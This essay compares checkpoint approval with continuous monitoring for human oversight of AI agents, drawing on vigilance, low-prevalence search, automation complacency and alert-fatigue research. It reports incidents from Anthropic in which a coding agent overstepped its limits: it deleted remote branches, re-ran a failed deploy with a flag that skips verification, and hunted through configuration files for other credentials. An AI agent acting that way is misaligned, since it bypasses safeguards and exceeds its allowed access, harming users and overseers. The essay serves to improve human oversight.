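# Occasional checkpoints or continuous monitoring: how people should oversee AI agents

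## What are the two ways of overseeing an agent, and what does it mean to compare them?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or using websites. People who hand work to an agent usually want a way to check and stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines this human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening in it to reduce risk. The paper is partly a response to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems.

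An oversight regime is a rule for when a person looks at an agent's work, what the person sees and whether the agent waits for them. Checkpoint approval and continuous monitoring are at opposite ends of the debate. Under checkpoint approval, the agent stops at a few chosen points and continues only if a person agrees. Under continuous monitoring, a person watches the agent's activity as it happens and steps in when something looks wrong. Both require human attention, so a natural way to compare them is by how many failures each catches per hour of a person's time. A failure here is an action or series of actions that the responsible person would have stopped if they had understood it.

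### One task under three regimes

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to clean up the old branches in a code repository and then deploy the software. A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Local branches are on the programmer's own machine, and remote branches are on a server that colleagues share. Deploying the software means putting the new version into live use.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes real sessions in which both parts of this task went wrong for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In one, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches. It listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the local copies. In another, a deploy command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with a flag that skips verification.

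Under checkpoint approval, the agent might contact the programmer three times: with a plan, before deleting anything on the server, and before deploying. In between, the programmer does other work. A risk gate, which is a rule or classifier, determines which actions must wait for approval. If the gate covers remote deletions, the programmer reads the command before any branch is deleted. But the agent can skip a check on a second deploy attempt without anyone being told if the gate covers only the first.

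Under per-action approval, the agent asks permission for every action, or nearly every one. The same job might produce sixty requests, including two that matter but look much like the rest.

Under continuous monitoring, the agent doesn't ask the programmer anything. The programmer watches commands and results scroll by, ready to interrupt. An attentive programmer might become suspicious when the agent lists remote branches, one step before the damage. But the delete command takes about a second and may well finish before the programmer has read it.

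### Why "human in the loop" is too broad a name

"Human in the loop" can refer to approval at checkpoints or approval of every action, which causes confusion. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to several fields. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorises a consequential act; and in machine learning, the person's responses become training data. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, in a talk summarised by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, uses it for human approval of an AI system's output, and "human on the loop" for monitoring with the possibility of intervention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same distinction between in-the-loop checkpoints and on-the-loop monitoring. Under either definition,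 the agent could ask for approval often or rarely. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* applies "human in the loop" to a person who reviews every command.

Frequency matters because people seem to treat rare and constant requests differently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Plans invite disagreement about taste and direction, while most single actions are harmless and even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The rates therefore don't show how much better people judge plans. Still, the gap is large enough that nobody should treat findings about one kind of approval as findings about the other. Approval fatigue, the habit of agreeing to requests without examining them, grows with the number of requests, so a checkpoint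 that comes up twice a day should not be assumed to cause as much of it as constant requests do.

The two differ in degree, and Anthropic's *permission modes* page shows how one product can offer several points on the range between them. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, which is close to per-action approval. In auto mode, now the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions, a second AI model reviews actions in the person's place and by default blocks production deploys, among other things. Users can also add rules that require a human checkpoint before commands they choose.

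### Trigger, waiting and context

The regimes differ mainly in three features, and the first is what brings the person's attention to the agent. Under per-action approval, it is the agent's next action. With checkpoints, somebody or something has to choose the moment. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes three ways to do this: a rule set in advance, a request from an uncertain agent, or a decision by the coordinating software when it detects unusual behaviour or accumulating cost. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Singapore's governance framework for agents names high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and user-defined boundaries as triggers. Continuous monitoring has no such trigger, so it depends on the person noticing when something needs attention, and therefore on how well they resist the vigilance decrement,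 the decline in people's detection of rare signals the longer they watch.

A slow human response delays the work if the agent waits for it, and weakens protection if the agent carries on. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes one arrangement in between, in which the controlling software traces which planned actions depend on a held action and lets the others proceed. The programmer's agent could then keep running tests while the branch deletion waited for approval.

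Continuous monitoring can also give a person more context than checkpoints do, though this advantage is less clear than it looks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a low-level command. For example, "Delete stale branches, then deploy" is a good plan, but it doesn't show that the pattern in the delete command will match a colleague's work. Even an approver who sees the exact command has to reconstruct what led to it if they have been away. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a good decision at that point requires knowing the agent's goals, current state, prior actions and multi-step plan, among other things, and that present interfaces do not support that load. A person who has watched from the start has this history only if they kept up with it, and agents produce reasoning, commands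 and output faster than most people can read them.

Products mix these features. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email ("watch mode"), and declines some high-risk tasks. One task could therefore require both checkpoint approval and continuous monitoring within a few minutes.

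Some oversight falls outside both regimes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies four forms of oversight among software developers: setting limits before the task, planning jointly with the agent, watching it in real time, and reviewing the result afterwards. Work done beforehand changes how many failures are left to catch. Review afterwards helps only with failures that have not yet caused harm.

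### Five roles for the user

The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* offers a finer scheme, which sorts agents into five levels by the role they leave to the user. Its central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, so the same model with the same tools can run at any of the five levels.

At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who does the planning and asks the agent for help. A collaborator shares planning and execution with the agent and can take over its part of the work at any time. A consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent leads, and can pause it or ask for changes but may be unable to take direct control. An approver hears from the agent only when it cannot resolve a problem or needs credentials or approval for a consequential action. At the top level, the user is an observer, who can read the activity logs but can intervene only with an emergency off-switch.

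The approver role closely matches checkpoint approval. In the essay's example, the user specifies beforehand which actions need approval, which amounts to setting a risk gate. The observer role matches continuous monitoring only partly. In both cases the agent works without asking, but a person monitoring a coding agent can typically interrupt it, correct it and restart it. The essay assigns those powers to lower levels of autonomy. An observer also isn't required to watch. Per-action approval belongs near the bottom of the scale, because the essay counts even a capable agent as having low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

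The ladder ranks agents by independence, but human effort does not fall steadily as independence rises. An observer who actually watches for three hours gives far more attention than an approver who answers four requests.

### What has to happen for a catch

A catch is a failure that someone recognises and stops or reverses before it does harm. This requires four things in sequence: the person must look in time, recognise the failure, be able to act, and take an action that works.

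The chain condenses five preconditions given by Gaube and colleagues. Three concern monitoring: the relevant information is available, the person detects it, and the person interprets it correctly. Two concern intervention: the person is able to act, which includes having the authority, skill and willingness, and a feasible intervention exists. Langer and colleagues include a similar list from work with the researcher Sarah Sterz, in which an effective overseer has control over the system, knowledge of the situation and fitting intentions. Intentions matter because someone whose bonus depends on shipping today may see the skipped check and let it pass.

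If *F* failures occur during a task, the expected number of catches is

expected catches = *F* × *P*(looks in time) × *P*(recognises) × *P*(can act) × *P*(action works)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Take ten failures and put every probability at 0.8, which sounds respectable. The product is about 0.41, so the person catches four of the ten. The weakest link also sets a ceiling. With the first probability at 0.2, flawless performance everywhere else still catches only two. Where failures differ a lot from one another, the calculation should run separately for each kind, with the results added up, because averages can hide a kind that nobody ever catches.

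Checkpoints and continuous monitoring tend to fail at different steps. When an action needs approval, a checkpoint nearly guarantees that the person looks in time and can stop it, because the agent waits and a refused command does not run. The approver can still fail to recognize a problem, and there is no chance of looking in time at actions that don't need approval. Continuous monitoring covers every action in principle, but the person has to be looking at the right second, and any intervention starts late. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks might not be effective against agents, and that a rollback may be impossible for consequential, irreversible actions. A leaked password, for example, cannot be made secret again, although deleted branches can be restored if a colleague still has a copy.

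Even a refusal may not stop an agent. When a failed check blocked the agent in the deploy incident, its next step was a command that bypassed the check.

### Catches per hour, and what the ratio leaves out

Catches per hour is the number of expected catches divided by the hours of human attention spent. If the four catches above took two hours, the rate is two per hour. The hours should include the time an approver spends reading the request and recalling where the task stood, as well as deciding, and all the time a monitor spends watching, even when nothing happens.

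The ratio is useful because human attention is scarce, but it is crude and can make the worse arrangement look better. Suppose an agent's work in one afternoon contains ten failures. One programmer spends six minutes on a single deploy request and stops one failure, a rate of ten per hour. Another watches for two hours and stops eight, a rate of four per hour. The first programmer looks more efficient but let nine failures through. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those failures were.

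Severity is therefore the first thing to add back to the comparison. In its review of flagged sessions, Anthropic graded harm from 0 to 10, with 0 for a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 for production-level damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. A plain count of catches gives the scratch file and the database equal weight. Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness to include both the likelihood and the severity of harms, which is closer to what an employer or a regulator would care about.

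The ratio also leaves out harmless work that the person stops by mistake and the time an agent spends idle while it waits for an answer. A worse agent raises the ratio, because an agent that fails twice as often gives its overseer twice as many failures to catch. Comparisons therefore make sense only for the same agent on the same tasks. They are most informative when they also hold something else constant, such as total hours, to see which regime lets less harm through, or tolerated harm, to see which needs fewer hours. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends a wider set of measures for oversight: detection, quality of intervention, time, mental load and how well recovery goes.

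### Hits, misses, false alarms and base rates

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, a framework psychologists use for decisions based on uncertain evidence. It sorts a person's judgements by whether the action was actually a failure. A hit is a failure that the person flags, and it becomes a catch only if the later steps in the chain also succeed. A miss is a failure that the person lets through. A false alarm is a harmless action that the person flags or stops. The base rate is the share of all actions that are failures.

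A reviewer who grows more suspicious will miss fewer failures but raise more false alarms, interrupting harmless work, without becoming any more skilled. The base rate of failures matters just as much. The table shows the results for an imaginary reviewer checking 10,000 actions. Their skill stays constant, so they always flag 80% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of harmless actions.

| Base rate | Failures | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of flags that are real failures |
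|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 400 | 100 | 190 | 68% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 40 | 10 | 199 | 17% |
| 0.05% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 200 | 2% |

In the bottom row, the reviewer is wrong 49 times out of 50 when they object. They are exactly as skilled as in the top row, but make a hundredth as many correct objections for the same amount of reading. Someone in that position would probably come to object with less conviction.

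Real failure rates for agents are hard to estimate, but some evidence suggests that irreversible failures, the worst kind, are rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through software, and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Most of those were presumably not failures, since irreversible actions include routine ones like sending an email to a customer, so irreversible failures must be rarer still if the classification is right.

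A risk gate raises the base rate of failures among the actions a person sees. Suppose that, in the middle row, a gate picks out 200 of the 10,000 actions, including 30 of the 50 failures. Then 15% of the actions the person sees are failures, but the person never sees the other 20 failures.

### Failures that strike at once and failures that build up

Failures differ in how soon their harm becomes irreversible, as well as in how severe it is. Some do irreversible harm immediately, as when an agent publishes a secret key or wipes a database that has no backup. Even an alert overseer is too late if they react after the command has run. To catch these failures, either a gate has to make the agent wait for approval, or a watcher has to spot the warning signs a step earlier. Gates tend to suit these failures because a destructive command is often recognisable by its form.

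Other failures build up slowly. An agent may misread the purpose of a program early on and write twenty files on that assumption, each one reasonable by itself. It may run up a bill through thousands of cheap operations. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* notes that simple errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes, and it also mentions harms that take far longer, such as people losing their own skills. Slow failures leave time to step in, but they are hard to notice. One incident Anthropic describes falls between the two kinds. An agent met an authentication error and began searching through configuration files and stored settings for other access tokens. Someone approving each search separately would probably let it pass, but someone who saw five in a row would recognise that the agent was looking for credentials.

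Catching a slow failure requires context more than constant presence. A person who read through the accumulated changes every half hour could spot a wrong assumption about as well as someone who watched continuously, and in a fraction of the time. But periodic reading can miss other failures. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that intervening on every action destroys the autonomy that made the agent worth using, while intervening on aggregated patterns is too coarse to prevent harms whose pattern becomes clear only afterwards. It proposes writing down rules, limits and conditions for escalation, meaning the points at which the agent must pass a decision to a person, before the work begins. This shifts the effort earlier and depends on somebody having foreseen the failure.

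## How well do people watch continuously for rare failures?

Psychologists have studied the vigilance decrement since the Second World War, when Britain's armed forces wanted to know why radar operators missed more echoes late in a shift than early in it. The psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a test in which people watched a blank clock face with one pointer that moved one step every second. At irregular intervals the pointer moved two steps at once, which they had to report.

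Mackworth's 1948 sessions lasted two hours, with twelve double steps in each half hour. People caught about 85% of them in the first half hour and about 75% in the second, then stayed roughly at that level to the end. The share they missed therefore rose from about 15% to 25%, an increase of two-thirds. Noyes, in a short history of the field, adds that people took longer to respond as the session went on.

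The decline can be steeper. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, redraws curves from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. In two of them, the detection rate fell from near 70% to just above 50%. The decline can also start sooner. In one study that compared people with jumping spiders, people's detection rate fell from about 80% to 70% in about twelve minutes. By contrast, *Predicting Human Performance III*, an early attempt to pool results for simple visual signals, describes only a small loss, nearly all of it in about the first 35 minutes.

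Sometimes people notice a signal late rather than missing it. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, had 52 people watch a screen with sixteen targets for two hours and report ten changes in each half hour. They took significantly longer to spot the changes as the session went on. Someone watching an agent delete branches with a similar delay may notice too late to stop it.

### Caution, sensitivity and lapses

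Signal detection theory separates two of the reasons people can catch fewer failures late in a watch. Their sensitivity may fall, meaning they get worse at telling failures from harmless actions, or their response bias may shift, meaning they want more evidence before they object.

Suppose each action gives the watcher some feeling of suspicion. Failures feel more suspicious on average, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The watcher flags anything above a cutoff *k*, measured from the average harmless action, and the position of that cutoff is their bias. If both ranges follow a normal curve with the same spread, then

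hit rate = Φ(*d′* − *k*)  and  false alarm rate = Φ(−*k*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*. The table starts with a watcher who has *d′* = 2 and *k* = 1.5, then changes one thing at a time.

| Watcher | Failures flagged | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At the start (*d′* = 2, *k* = 1.5) | 69% | 6.7% |
| More cautious about objecting (*k* = 2) | 50% | 2.3% |
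| Less sensitive (*d′* = 1.5) | 50% | 6.7% |
| Unchanged, but thinking of something else 28% of the time | 50% | 4.8% |

All three tired watchers catch half the failures and differ only in their false alarms. Researchers have argued for sixty years about whether watchers lose sensitivity or become more cautious, because people in most vigilance experiments raise hardly any false alarms. If a watcher wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand to begin with, growing caution can barely lower that rate, so the fall in hits looks like lost sensitivity.

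Thomson and colleagues made this objection in 2016 and tested it with decoys. People watched a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals, and one group also saw the names of other creatures, which prompted false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to only the targets and decoys, they found that people had become more cautious but no less sensitive. Critics replied that Thomson's group had left out large parts of the literature, and the review supports that criticism.

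More recent work gives lapses a bigger role. McCarley and Yamani (2021) compared responses to weak and strong signals early and late in a session, and found that people became less sensitive, more cautious and more prone to lapses. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to a large earlier data set and attributed the apparent loss of sensitivity to lapses. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, attributed the decline in their own task to greater caution. On balance, the evidence now seems to favour caution and lapses as the usual causes, with a real loss of sensitivity in some demanding tasks.

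People overseeing an agent may miss a failure because they are reluctant to raise a false alarm or because their attention has drifted, and the two causes call for different responses. An employer can tell cautious watchers that false alarms are welcome, but this won't help watchers who aren't paying attention.

### Which tasks produce a large decline

The psychologist Raja Parasuraman found in the late 1970s that sensitivity fell mainly when events came quickly and the watcher also had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In one of his experiments, some people listened for a tone that was slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Others listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, which they could judge from that sound alone. Sensitivity declined only for those who had to remember the usual loudness, and only when the sounds came thirty times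 a minute instead of fifteen. People in every group became more cautious.

See, Howe, Warm and Dember (1995) then pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies. For each condition, they divided the drop in sensitivity from the first period of the watch to the last by the experiment's remaining random variation. The average was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and the great majority of conditions showed some drop. They concluded that lost sensitivity was much more common than earlier reviewers had thought. Their analysis predates the objection about scarce false alarms, so the average may reflect some growing caution as well as lost sensitivity.

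The predicted drop depended on the task as well as the pace of events, so pace alone is a poor guide. When watchers judged brightness or loudness against a remembered standard, the predicted drop rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at sixty events a minute. When they could compare letters or numbers on the spot, it rose to about 0.5. But when they had to compare letters or numbers with memory, a faster pace did not predict a larger drop.

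Whether the signal stays visible also matters. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays visible, but most laboratory signals disappear. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, for example, 56 people watched a stream of images that each lasted 0.8 seconds and had to report the few that lasted 1.2 seconds. Detection declined reliably, but anyone who looked away for a second could not go back to see what they had missed.

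### Why people stop noticing

Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues (2008) set out two rival explanations. The older one, underload, is that a dull task gives people too little to do, so their attention drifts. The other, resource depletion, is that sustained watching wears down their capacity for effort.

People describe watching as hard work, which underload alone would not predict. Grier (2003) cites several studies in which people rated vigilance tasks high on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental workload. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) combined such ratings with evidence on behaviour, brain activity and stress. Watching left people less engaged and more distressed, especially when the task was harder. Blood flow to the brain fell as detection did, but held steady in people who looked at the same display with nothing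 to find. Boredom alone is unlikely to explain that difference, since both groups looked at the same dull screen.

Depletion also fits the finding that fast, memory-heavy tasks wear down sensitivity most. It fits less well with another of Mackworth's findings, that a telephone call in the middle of the session could restore performance, because a call provides little rest. High workload scores are ambiguous too, since fighting boredom may itself be tiring.

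The third candidate, mind-wandering, explains lapses directly and is compatible with the other two, because bored people and tired people may both lose focus. A fourth explanation, which requires neither boredom nor fatigue, is that people may begin a watch expecting more signals than there are, then report fewer as they learn how rare the signals are. When the psychologist A. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978, he found strong support for this as a major cause of watchers' growing reluctance to report signals. On this account, a watcher who objects less often over time is adapting sensibly to the rarity of failures, and will miss failures as a result.

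*The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation covers all the findings and that several causes probably operate at once. That seems right, and it means that no single fix, such as rest, stimulation or urging people to try harder, will fully restore a watcher's performance.

### Rare targets

The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection as people spend longer watching. Rarity can separately cause people to miss a target, even one that stays in full view.

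In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport X-rays. Each image stayed on screen until the person answered. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This increase in misses as targets become rarer is called the low-prevalence effect, and it occurs partly because people give up sooner when they expect to find nothing.

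People seem to miss even more when targets are much rarer. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

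Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, suspected that many misses were errors in pressing the key. After a long run of empty images, people got into a rhythm of answering "nothing there" and noticed the target just as they pressed the key. When they could correct their last answer, they fixed most of these misses. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used more complex baggage images, people missed many rare targets even though they could go back. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too, not just student volunteers.

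Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked people's eyes as they searched for two rare shapes among 24 items. Without any help, people missed 32% of the targets. In a little over half of the misses, they had never looked directly at the target. In the others, they had looked at it and still answered that nothing was there.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer explanation. Its 60 participants each searched 1,420 displays, with targets in either 10% or 50% of them. A quarter of the displays were followed by a question about whether participants had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind-wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. It is unlikely to be the only cause, because mind-wandering made people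 slower, yet they answered faster on empty displays when targets were rare. Ending the search early probably contributes too.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

A person overseeing an agent watches for rare failures in a system that mostly does the job well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this situation in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They had 40 people work at a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed.

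For some participants, the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it alternated between those rates every ten minutes. After about twenty minutes, people with the variable system caught 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while people with the constant one caught only 33%. This reduced checking of a system that has usually been right is called automation complacency. It appeared even when the constant system caught only about 56% of malfunctions, so predictability seems to have mattered more than quality.

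People became complacent only when they had other tasks. When they had just the gauges to watch, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. A programmer who does nothing but watch an agent may therefore do quite well for a while, but one who answers email while watching is more like the people who caught a third of the failures.

In those experiments the automation failed repeatedly, but a good agent might fail only once in an afternoon. *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested that case. Only about half of the people with several tasks noticed the failure when it came early in the session, and fewer did when it came late. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it.

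Passive watching also weakens a person's understanding of the situation. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions alone, with a system that advised them, with one that acted if they consented, with one that acted unless they objected, or with one that decided everything. Then the system failed and everyone had to carry on by hand. People who had only watched full automation were slower to take over and had lost some situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. They had taken in the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of their meaning. The losses were smaller at the intermediate levels, where people still had some part in the decisions.

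A continuous monitor may therefore see every command and still have no clear idea of what the agent is trying to do.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was paid to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and step in if needed. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs second by second what the operator was doing.

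The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. A camera in the car showed that, for 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. In the last three minutes or so she looked down 23 times. She began the final glance six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it.

The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her correctly. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had only two to four seconds to start braking and prevent the crash. The operator was the only remaining protection, because Uber had switched off the car's factory emergency braking during tests and had designed its own software to leave the most severe emergencies to the operator.

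Watching a show on the job differs from the vigilance decrement, which affects people who are trying hard. Uber had banned phone use, and the operator broke the rule. Still, the NTSB calls her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and criticises Uber for failing to plan for it. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings that would have shown what operators were doing.

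Earlier in the trip, about nineteen minutes before the crash, the car alerted the operator that its driving system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. A single instance proves little, but it suggests that someone who watches badly may still respond quickly to a clear alert.

Afterwards Uber put a second operator back in the car and added a camera system that sends an alert when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. Monitoring the operator as well as the car takes more human hours for each failure caught.

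### What the remedies gained

Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline in detection, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment, interrupting people for thirty seconds every five minutes, or about a tenth of the session, markedly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. Limits on how long air traffic controllers work at one position follow similar reasoning.

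The low-prevalence effect is harder to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven changes that Wolfe's group tried, including forced delays and pairs of searchers. Only short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether they were right improved detection of rare targets, and false alarms rose as well. Other researchers tried showing people which parts of a display they had not yet examined, or filming them as they searched, but neither reduced the effect. Money may help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal, although prevalence influenced people more strongly than reward did.

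Airports use a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener that the image was a test. The system is mainly for training and checking staff, but Becker and colleagues tested whether adding fake targets like these also helps people find real ones. In their eye-tracking experiment, the hit rate on real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6% when fake ones were added, with no significant change in false alarms.

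Seeding let fewer failures through, but it also reduced the number of real targets people caught per hour. That version of the task had 150 ordinary displays, 30 of them with a real target, and the researchers added 50 seeded ones. People found about two more of the 30 real targets but had to look at a third more displays, so real targets found per display viewed fell by about a sixth. Adding fewer seeded displays would mean less extra viewing, though it might also help less.

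Seeding may also help people find only the kind of failure that is seeded. In another of the experiments, people searched for two kinds of target, but only one kind was seeded. They got better at finding that kind and no better at finding the other. An overseer trained on seeded password leaks might therefore get better at noticing leaks but no better at noticing that an agent has misread its instructions. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also reports, in its full title, that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

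Brief returns to manual work are meant to reduce complacency. They are a form of adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between person and machine during the work. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, present adaptive automation as a way to keep automation's benefits while reducing its drawbacks. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a brief return to manual work over three half-hour sessions in the flight simulator. Everyone was poor at catching automation failures for the first 40 minutes. Some participants then took over the gauges for ten minutes before returning them to automatic control. Afterwards they caught significantly more failures than people whose gauges had stayed automatic.

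Doing the task by hand for ten minutes out of ninety is reasonable if the effect lasts. A programmer might do the equivalent by writing one part of the code themselves, which could also refresh their understanding of the project. But a programmer taking over from an agent would have to work out what it had done, which nobody in the simulator had to do.

### How much does this resemble reading an agent's log?

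Most of the differences between an agent's log and Mackworth's clock make the log easier to monitor. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts vigilance experiments, in which people look for brief signals, with medical screening, in which an image stays visible until the expert moves on. A log is more like the medical image, because someone who looks away for a minute can scroll back. Broadbent's conclusion about lasting signals suggests that detection would decline little or not at all.

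The low-prevalence effect occurs even when images stay on the screen, so it may also affect people reading logs. Their main risk is probably moving on too soon. The laboratory results may understate this risk, because many of these experiments put a target in one display out of ten, and an agent's serious failures could be far rarer.

A reader who follows the story in a log may stay engaged for longer than someone counting pointer steps. But the reader also has to rely on memory. To see that a delete command is too broad, they must compare it with an instruction given an hour earlier. Comparison with memory was one of the conditions under which Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell, although the pooled results for letters and numbers suggest that a faster pace need not make the decline worse.

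Overseers also don't know what they are looking for. Volunteers in these studies looked for an exact target, such as a letter T or a double step. An agent can fail in ways that nobody listed beforehand, and each kind of failure may be extremely rare even if failures as a whole are not. Asking a different question may help. When researchers asked people which item in a display most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was there, the low-prevalence effect disappeared. It returned once people also had to decide whether the chosen item was a target. An overseer could still ask which five actions in the last hour look most worrying, and then examine those properly.

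The log's biggest advantage is that the reader can pause, but pausing is hard to combine with continuous monitoring. The agent keeps working while the reader goes back over a suspicious line, so the reader must skim to avoid falling behind. If the agent waits, the reader can take as long as they need to judge the line, but the pause is then a kind of checkpoint.

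## How well do people decide when they are asked only at checkpoints?

An agent that stops for approval gives the person time to judge its next action, but frequent requests lead to approval fatigue. Asking less often reduces the fatigue, but the person then loses track of the agent's work and has more to catch up on at each request.

### Agreeing by habit

Computer users had spent decades clicking through dialog boxes before agents began asking them for permission. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that made the choice sound voluntary both made people less likely to consent. Böhme and Köpsell infer that people have learned to accept anything that resembles a software licence agreement, so they agree less readily when a dialog looks different. The habit is more striking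 in users of a privacy tool, who presumably care about consent more than most people do.

People still heed some warnings despite habit. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. When a browser warned of malware or a fraudulent site, people continued past only 9% to 23% of the warnings, depending on the browser and the threat. When the browser couldn't confirm a site's identity, they continued past 33% of Firefox's warnings and 70% of Chrome's.

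People probably ignored identity warnings more often than malware and fraud warnings because more of them were false alarms. Nearly all the malware and fraud warnings were correct, while identity warnings often came from a harmless mistake in a site's setup. But false alarms don't explain the gap between the two browsers. Firefox required three clicks to get past an identity warning and then remembered the decision, whereas Chrome required one click and repeated the warning on every visit. Repetition may have mattered, since Akhawe and Felt found that people paid less attention when warnings were more frequent. The number of clicks is a weaker explanation, because Chrome users got past malware warnings more often than Firefox users, even though it took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox.

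Google later redesigned Chrome's identity warning to make the safe choice more prominent, and the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. But Malkin and Egelman note evidence that many people still don't understand such warnings (*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, 2018). This lack of understanding is tolerable when heeding a warning only means leaving a website. Someone approving an agent's actions has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because refusing everything would make the agent useless.

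Doctors face a similar problem with the alerts that pop up while they work. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary-care clinicians received over three and a half years. The reminders concerned recommended care, such as vaccinations, while the drug alerts warned of allergies and interactions. Overriding a drug alert is much like approving an agent's risky action, because the prescription goes ahead. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

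For each additional reminder clinicians received per patient visit, the share they accepted was about 30% lower, such as 14% instead of 20%. The acceptance rate was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Neither the number of patients nor the number of visits made a clear difference.

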